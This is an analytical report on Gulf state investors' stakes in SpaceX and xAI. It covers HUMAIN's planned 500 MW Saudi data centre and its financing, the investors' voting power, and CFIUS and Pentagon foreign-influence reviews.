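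One loan is for grid connections that could serve the whole xAI site twice over, while the other is for chips that would fill only half of the site's first phase. Starting with the grid makes sense because substations and power lines take years to build and chips go out of date quickly. However, neither loan has any stated link to xAI, and HUMAIN has several other projects that need power.

Connecting a data centre to the grid doesn't add generating capacity. Saudi Arabia may need another 2.5 to 5 GW of it by 2030 for its data centres, according to *Saudi Arabia’s AI race puts power infrastructure to the test* (Al-Kinani, 2026).

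The full site might cost roughly $11 billion, based on the chip loan and a recent tender. The loan works out at $11.7 million per megawatt, or about $5.9 billion for 500 MW. MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026) reports that in October HUMAIN invited bids to build a 100 MW data centre in Riyadh at an estimated cost of $1 billion. At that price, building 500 MW would cost another $5 billion. The total is more than four times the cash that Aramco is putting into HUMAIN in 2026. This estimate may well be too low, because a loan often covers only part of the cost of the chips.

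HUMAIN would need much less money if xAI bought the chips itself, and a firm contract from xAI would make borrowing easier. According to Nexithon Technologies, Infra completes a loan only once customers have contracted for at least half of a project's capacity or are in advanced negotiations. Half of a 500 MW site would be 250 MW. A framework agreement might not count.

### The position in December 2026

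The xAI site was still only a plan in early December 2026. *xAI and Humain to Build 500MW Saudi Arabia Data Center* (Oladimeji, 2025) noted in the week of the announcement that the companies had not revealed a location, and none has become public since. There is no public record of construction, chip deliveries or a lease for the site. HUMAIN's last known statement about it dates from February 2026, and SpaceX is not known to have reported any progress.

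Silence alone is weak evidence, since companies often negotiate leases in private. It is stronger evidence here because HUMAIN has been announcing its other projects in some detail.

| Project | Capacity | Stage | Customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI site | 500 MW or more, starting with 50 MW | Framework agreement, November 2025 | xAI |
| Oxagon, Red Sea coast | 100 MW, in a first phase of 360 MW | Under construction | Nebius, up to 50 MW (preliminary) |
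| Al-Saad, Riyadh | 100 MW, with an option for 200 MW | Out to tender, October 2026 | Not named |
| Expansion with Nvidia | 84 MW | First chips planned for late 2026 | US company, 50 MW (not named); HUMAIN's own cloud service |

Oxagon is the furthest along. HUMAIN and the developer DataVolt have started building the first 100 MW of a campus there that could eventually reach 1.5 GW. MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026) gives 2028 as the date for the first 100 MW, while Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026) reports that it will open in phases from the last quarter of 2027. Nebius, a Dutch AI cloud company, signed a preliminary agreement as the campus's first customer in October 2026, so xAI had evidently not taken space there by then.

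HUMAIN also has a contract for AI data centres with Al Moammar Information Systems, a Saudi technology company. The companies expanded it from 50 MW to 250 MW, and it is now worth more than 8.77 billion riyals ($2.3 billion). That is $9.4 million per megawatt, close to the estimate for the Riyadh tender.

Hancock reported in September that HUMAIN planned 1.9 GW of AI computing capacity in Saudi Arabia by 2030, and by November the target was 3 GW. HUMAIN has finished none of the projects in the table, and even without the xAI site, it has years of planned work.

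The unnamed American customer in the October plan could be xAI. The 50 MW set aside for it matches the first phase Musk described, and the target date is June 2027. But Nebius is also taking 50 MW, so that may just be a convenient size for a first contract. HUMAIN has other American partners, including Amazon. In November 2025 the two companies announced a plan to put 150,000 Nvidia chips in Riyadh. The original report, The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026), does not identify the customer. The project still depended on final agreements.

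The war with Iran is one possible reason for delay, though neither HUMAIN nor xAI has linked it to the project. The war began on 28 February 2026, ten days after HUMAIN's last known statement about the xAI site. In September HUMAIN told Bloomberg its timeline was on track despite the war, and it has since gone out to tender in Riyadh and signed up Nebius. So the war has not stopped HUMAIN from building or finding foreign customers. It could still have affected xAI's plans, because a company choosing where to put billions of dollars' worth of chips has to consider the risk of attack and the cost of insurance.

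### Whether xAI still needs the site

xAI's need for computing has changed more than HUMAIN's plans have. In November 2025 it was a private company looking for more capacity. It now belongs to SpaceX, which rents large amounts of American capacity to xAI's competitors.

Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for capacity at Colossus and Colossus II, xAI's large American data centres. The terms are in the SpaceX prospectus, which Willison (2026) quotes. Google agreed to pay $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029, according to Bavto (2026). Together the two contracts are worth about $26 billion a year.

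xAI does not seem to be short of computing power for its own models. SpaceX rents the entire first Colossus site, with more than 220,000 chips, to Anthropic, a competitor. That is probably more chips than the Saudi site would hold, though the Saudi chips would be newer. SpaceX also trained Grok 5 at Colossus II while it leased out other capacity.

SpaceX might still have a use for more capacity, because renting it out has become one of its main businesses. Its AI division, which also includes Grok and X, had revenue of $7.56 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $2.56 billion in the second, according to *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026). SpaceX as a whole spent $19.6 billion on capital investment in the third quarter. It could rent a Saudi data centre from HUMAIN and lease it to others, if the contract and the export licence allowed it.

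Cost is the best argument for building in Saudi Arabia. The kingdom estimates that it can run AI software for 30% less than in the United States, thanks to cheap energy and quick permits, but no one has yet tested this at a large site. A Saudi site would also be closer to users in the Middle East and parts of Asia, which helps more with answering users' questions than with training models.

Either side can end the Anthropic agreements with 90 days' notice, so SpaceX could also get that American capacity back within months if xAI needed more computing power. HUMAIN's first 100 MW at Oxagon, already under construction, will be ready in late 2027 at the earliest. A site that HUMAIN has yet to start would probably take longer, so it would be of little use to xAI for the next one or two generations of Grok.

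## What influence the investors could have

The Gulf investors could influence xAI by voting their SpaceX shares, offering or withholding future money, or attaching conditions to an investment. Their votes give them almost no influence. Saudi Arabia could have much more as the lab's landlord and customer, but only if the Saudi data centre opens or Saudi ministries start using Grok.

### Votes and board seats

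SpaceX has two types of voting share, Class A with one vote each and Class B with ten. Kingdom Holding owns Class A shares, while Musk owns more than 90% of the Class B shares. SpaceX put his voting power at 85.1% before the listing and 84.4% after it, including shares he had options to buy. Without the options, the figure in the prospectus is 82.4%.

After the listing there were about 7.49 billion Class A shares and 5.60 billion Class B shares, which together carry 63.5 billion votes. Kingdom Holding's 42.4 million shares therefore have 0.067% of the votes, about a fifth of its percentage of the shares. The table uses the same totals for the other investors.

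| Investor | Class A shares | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| PIF | 154.1 million | 0.24% |
| Kingdom Holding | 42.4 million | 0.07% |
| Prince Alwaleed, personally | About 36 million (estimate) | 0.06% |
| HUMAIN | About 28.5 million (estimate) | 0.04% |
| QIA | Not disclosed | Under 0.6% |
| MGX | Not disclosed | Under 0.6% |

The prospectus named no Gulf investor, so the 5% disclosure threshold sets the upper limit on what QIA and MGX could each hold. Five per cent of the Class A shares would be 374 million shares, or 0.59% of the votes. Even if both funds held just under that, the six investors together would have less than 2% of the votes.

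Gulf investors could not outvote Musk by winning over the other shareholders either. Class B holders elect 51% of the board by themselves, and only they can remove him as chief executive or chairman. His majority of the combined vote lets him choose the remaining directors too.

Small shareholders also find it hard to put a proposal to a vote. They must have held at least 3% of the voting shares for six months, a stake worth about $53 billion at the offering price. The known and estimated Gulf holdings come to just under 2% of the company. Shareholders can combine their holdings, so adding those of QIA and MGX might bring the total to 3%, but Musk could still vote the proposal down.

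None of the directors named in the June prospectus represents a Gulf investor. By contrast, one director, Antonio Gracias, has a position that would give an investor real influence. His firm, Valor Equity Partners, held 6.7% of the Class A shares after the listing and leases computing equipment to xAI under contracts worth about $20 billion.

Private side agreements are harder to rule out. The prospectus describes an investors' rights agreement from 2020, but the only rights it mentions help shareholders sell their shares to the public. That part of the prospectus covers deals with directors, executives and holders of more than 5%, so any promise by xAI to give HUMAIN or QIA regular access to confidential information would not necessarily appear there.

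Shareholders can also threaten to sell. But PIF's whole stake equals only about an eighth of the 1.3 billion shares that the lock-up agreements allowed other holders to sell after SpaceX's third-quarter results. Kingdom Holding has more to lose from a fall in SpaceX's share price than SpaceX does. Its SpaceX stake made up 27% of its gross assets at the end of June 2026, according to its own figures.

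### Future money

An investor with few votes can still influence a company that hopes to get more money from it. The investor may not have to ask for anything, because executives who expect to need billions from a government next year may avoid offending it now. Such influence is hard to prove or disprove, since much of it would consist of things the company decided not to do.

In July 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told staff in a message that the company would seek money from the UAE and Qatar even though this would "enrich dictators", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*. The message leaked to the magazine WIRED. Amodei had earlier argued that democracies should set the terms on which powerful AI enters the world.

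Amodei estimated that the Middle East had more than $100 billion in capital, and he thought that refusing the money would make it harder for Anthropic to stay at the frontier. Anthropic planned to accept only narrow, purely financial deals to limit investors' leverage over its technology, according to Particle.news' *Anthropic to Seek Gulf State Investments Despite Ethical Concerns*. The precaution suggests that Anthropic took the risk seriously, but it isn't evidence that Gulf investors have used such leverage at Anthropic, let alone at xAI.

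xAI was in a similar position while it was private and raising money every few months. It now belongs to a company that raised $75 billion from the public in one sale. Gulf funds wanted to take part in that sale too. PIF and the Kuwait Investment Authority each ordered between $1 billion and $5 billion of shares, according to unnamed people cited in Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Draws Billions in Orders From Middle East Funds* (2026). Even if SpaceX had filled both orders at the top of that range, the two funds would have supplied 13% of the money. The shares rose 19% on the first day, so SpaceX could probably have found other buyers.

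SpaceX may still need more capital. If it kept investing at its third-quarter rate and had no income from the business, the money from the listing would last less than a year. But a listed company can sell shares and bonds to a wide range of investors. The Gulf funds also have less to spend than usual because the war with Iran has disrupted their oil income, as Hancock noted in June. They therefore probably have less leverage over xAI through future funding than they did in 2024 or 2025.

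### HUMAIN's conditions

HUMAIN says it does not make passive investments and wants Saudi computing or jobs in return for its money. Its chief executive, Tareq Amin, set out that condition when discussing future investments, including a planned venture capital fund of $10 billion or more, according to Hancock. HUMAIN had bought its xAI shares months earlier.

The xAI deal nevertheless fits this policy, since the data centre agreement came three months before HUMAIN disclosed its investment. Neither company has said whether the investment depended on the agreement. If it did, HUMAIN used its money to influence where xAI puts some of its computers.

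HUMAIN's investment does not seem to have given it much influence over xAI so far. A year after the agreement, the data centre is still only a plan. An investor has the most bargaining power before it pays, and HUMAIN has already paid. It could sell its SpaceX shares, but that would not oblige xAI to rent anything.

Hussein Al-Attas, a Saudi financial adviser, argued in Asharq Al-Awsat's *Kingdom Holding-PIF Partnership Soars to $6.83 Billion on SpaceX Stake* that Saudi capital had gone from a passive source of funding to an active strategic partner in new industries. He gave no example of a Saudi investor changing a decision at SpaceX or xAI.

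### Hosting and government customers

To run Grok in a Saudi data centre, xAI would have to put a copy of the model there. The most valuable part is the weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone who copied them could run Grok without xAI's permission and retrain it to remove its safeguards.

HUMAIN would most likely own the building, so employees of a Saudi state company could have physical access to the machines. The Saudi authorities might also demand records of what people asked Grok. How much they could get would depend on Saudi law, the contract, and who held the encryption keys.

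xAI could reduce these risks by encrypting the weights, keeping its newest models in the United States, or using the Saudi site only for local customers. The security requirements in HUMAIN's chip licence are meant to keep technology away from hostile countries, and might do little for a Saudi user whose own government wanted to read their conversations.

American politicians have mostly discussed the risk to technology. After President Trump visited the Gulf in May 2025, Senate Democrats led by Elizabeth Warren and Chuck Schumer warned that his chip deals with Saudi Arabia and the UAE could endanger national security, according to The Media Line's *Senate Democrats Warn Against AI Chip Deals With Gulf States*. Axios' *Trump's AI deals in Gulf stir China fears back home* (2025) reported that both the Biden and Trump administrations had faced debates over whether to put business or security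 first, and that business seemed to be winning.

The Saudi government could have influence as a customer even without a data centre, if the planned nationwide deployment of Grok goes ahead. A ministry that wanted Grok to avoid sensitive topics, as HUMAIN's own Arabic model does, could cancel its contract if xAI refused. xAI would probably make such changes only for Saudi customers, because it can give the model different instructions for different users. The changes would then mainly harm Saudi users.

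Gulf governments also have some power over SpaceX as regulators. SpaceX needs each country's approval for its next satellite service for mobile phones, and by June 2026 only a limited number had granted it. But Gulf states also depend on SpaceX. In March, Iranian drone attacks hit or damaged three Amazon data centres in the UAE and Bahrain, and Hancock describes SpaceX's satellite internet service, Starlink, as an invaluable backup during such outages.

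### Saudi agents at Twitter

Saudi officials have previously obtained private data from Twitter by bribing an employee. Ahmad Abouammo managed Twitter's media partnerships in the Middle East and North Africa from 2013 to 2015. From December 2014 he took a $42,000 watch and two payments of $100,000 from a Saudi official and passed on confidential information about critics of the kingdom, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Twitter Employee Sentenced to 42 Months in Federal Prison*. The official ran the private office of a member of the royal family who later became deputy crown prince.

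A jury convicted Abouammo in August 2022. In June 2026, the Supreme Court overturned his conviction for falsifying a document because prosecutors had tried him in California for something he did in Seattle. Raymond (2026) reported in *US Supreme Court overturns ex-Twitter employee’s obstruction conviction in Saudi spy case* that the ruling didn't affect his convictions for fraud and for acting as an unregistered foreign agent.

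The Saudi government paid Twitter employees for user data, which is different from influence through shareholding. Prince Alwaleed and Kingdom Holding already owned Twitter shares at the time, but the Justice Department did not mention them in its account of the case. If the shares had given the government access to user data, it would have had less reason to pay employees for it. The case is only weak evidence about today's investors, because the prince was not a government official, whereas HUMAIN belongs to the state.

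The case shows that people close to the Saudi leadership wanted the data badly enough to break US law. X now belongs to the same company as Grok, so an employee there might have access to users' private messages, their conversations with Grok, or both. A foreign government could try to recruit that employee even if it owned no SpaceX shares.

### CFIUS and the Gulf stakes

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government agencies led by the Treasury, reviews foreign investments for national security risks. Until early 2020 it could not review minority stakes that gave the investor no control, according to Axios' *Elon Musk and Twitter's Saudi situation* (2022). It can now review some such stakes if the company has critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data.

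CFIUS can review an investment of any size in a company like xAI if the investor gets a board seat, access to non-public technical information, or a role in important decisions. It normally can't review a purely passive investment with 10% or less of the votes. The known Gulf stakes are far below 10%, so any case for a review would depend on unpublished side agreements. HUMAIN's statement that it doesn't make passive investments might interest CFIUS, but a promise to rent Saudi data centres is not one of the three rights.

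Senator Chris Murphy called for a review of the Saudi stake in Twitter in October 2022, just after Musk's takeover. He argued that the Saudis "have a clear interest in repressing political speech" and had become the platform's second-largest owner (Shepardson, 2022). The Treasury declined to comment. In his letter, Murphy also asked about changes to Twitter's governance and mentioned Qatar's investment, according to Winston & Strawn's *Senator wants Twitter probe by CFIUS* (2022).

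Twitter pointed out in a note on one of Murphy's posts that the prince and Kingdom Holding had not bought the company and were only keeping their investments from 2011 and 2015, according to The Washington Times (2022). This was correct but didn't fully answer Murphy, because the prince and Kingdom Holding had exchanged shares in a listed company for shares in a private one with a new owner, and the new shares could have come with different rights.

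After a CFIUS review, the Biden administration made a venture capital firm backed by Saudi Aramco sell its stake in Rain Neuromorphics, a Californian startup that designed AI chips, according to *U.S. Intervenes in Saudi-Backed AI Startup Deal Over Security* (Ronik, 2023). Aramco now owns 49% of HUMAIN.

There is no publicly known CFIUS review of the Gulf stakes in xAI, but CFIUS keeps its reviews confidential, so one may have happened. US policy has become more welcoming to investors from friendly countries. In February 2025, the Trump administration's America First Investment Policy promised a faster process for allied investors that keep their distance from adversaries such as China.

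SpaceX took orders from Gulf funds in its listing but excluded investors from mainland China and Hong Kong, according to Monexus (2026), which cited Bloomberg.

### SpaceX's classified contracts

A second test applies to SpaceX because it does classified work for the US government. The Pentagon checks such contractors for foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI). A company is under FOCI if a foreign interest has the power, directly or indirectly, to make decisions that could expose classified information or harm classified contracts. The Pentagon checks the contractor on a continuing basis, whereas CFIUS examines a particular investment.

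One factor is whether a foreign investor owns a majority or a "substantial minority" of the company. Contractors must generally report foreign holders of 5% or more of a class of shares, and no Gulf investor held that much of SpaceX when it listed. Contractors must also report significant foreign contracts, debts and income, so a large Saudi data centre contract could receive more attention than the shares.

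Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim have asked the Pentagon to examine SpaceX under these rules over alleged Chinese investment, but made no allegation about Gulf investors. In a letter published on 5 February (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026), they cited court testimony that an investor close to SpaceX's leadership had routed Chinese money into the company through the Caribbean. They asked whether investors linked to China or other adversaries had access to confidential information, and whether SpaceX was subject to any FOCI restrictions. The senators acknowledged that there was no public information on the size of Chinese investors' stake in SpaceX or whether those investors had any influence.

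Warren wrote to the Pentagon again in March, this time about its decision to give Grok access to classified systems. She was concerned about Grok's safeguards and the risk of leaks, according to *Warren Raises Questions About Pentagon Granting Classified Access to Elon Musk’s Grok* (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). The announcement of the letter doesn't mention Gulf money either, but it does show that xAI's own product, as well as SpaceX's rockets and satellites, now has a role in classified work.

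SpaceX has a strong reason to limit what foreign investors can see or decide. It warned in its prospectus that it could lose existing contracts and be unable to bid for some classified work if it failed to keep its security clearances. The Pentagon contracts that Warren and Kim mentioned were worth more than $3 billion, about as much as HUMAIN's investment in xAI.
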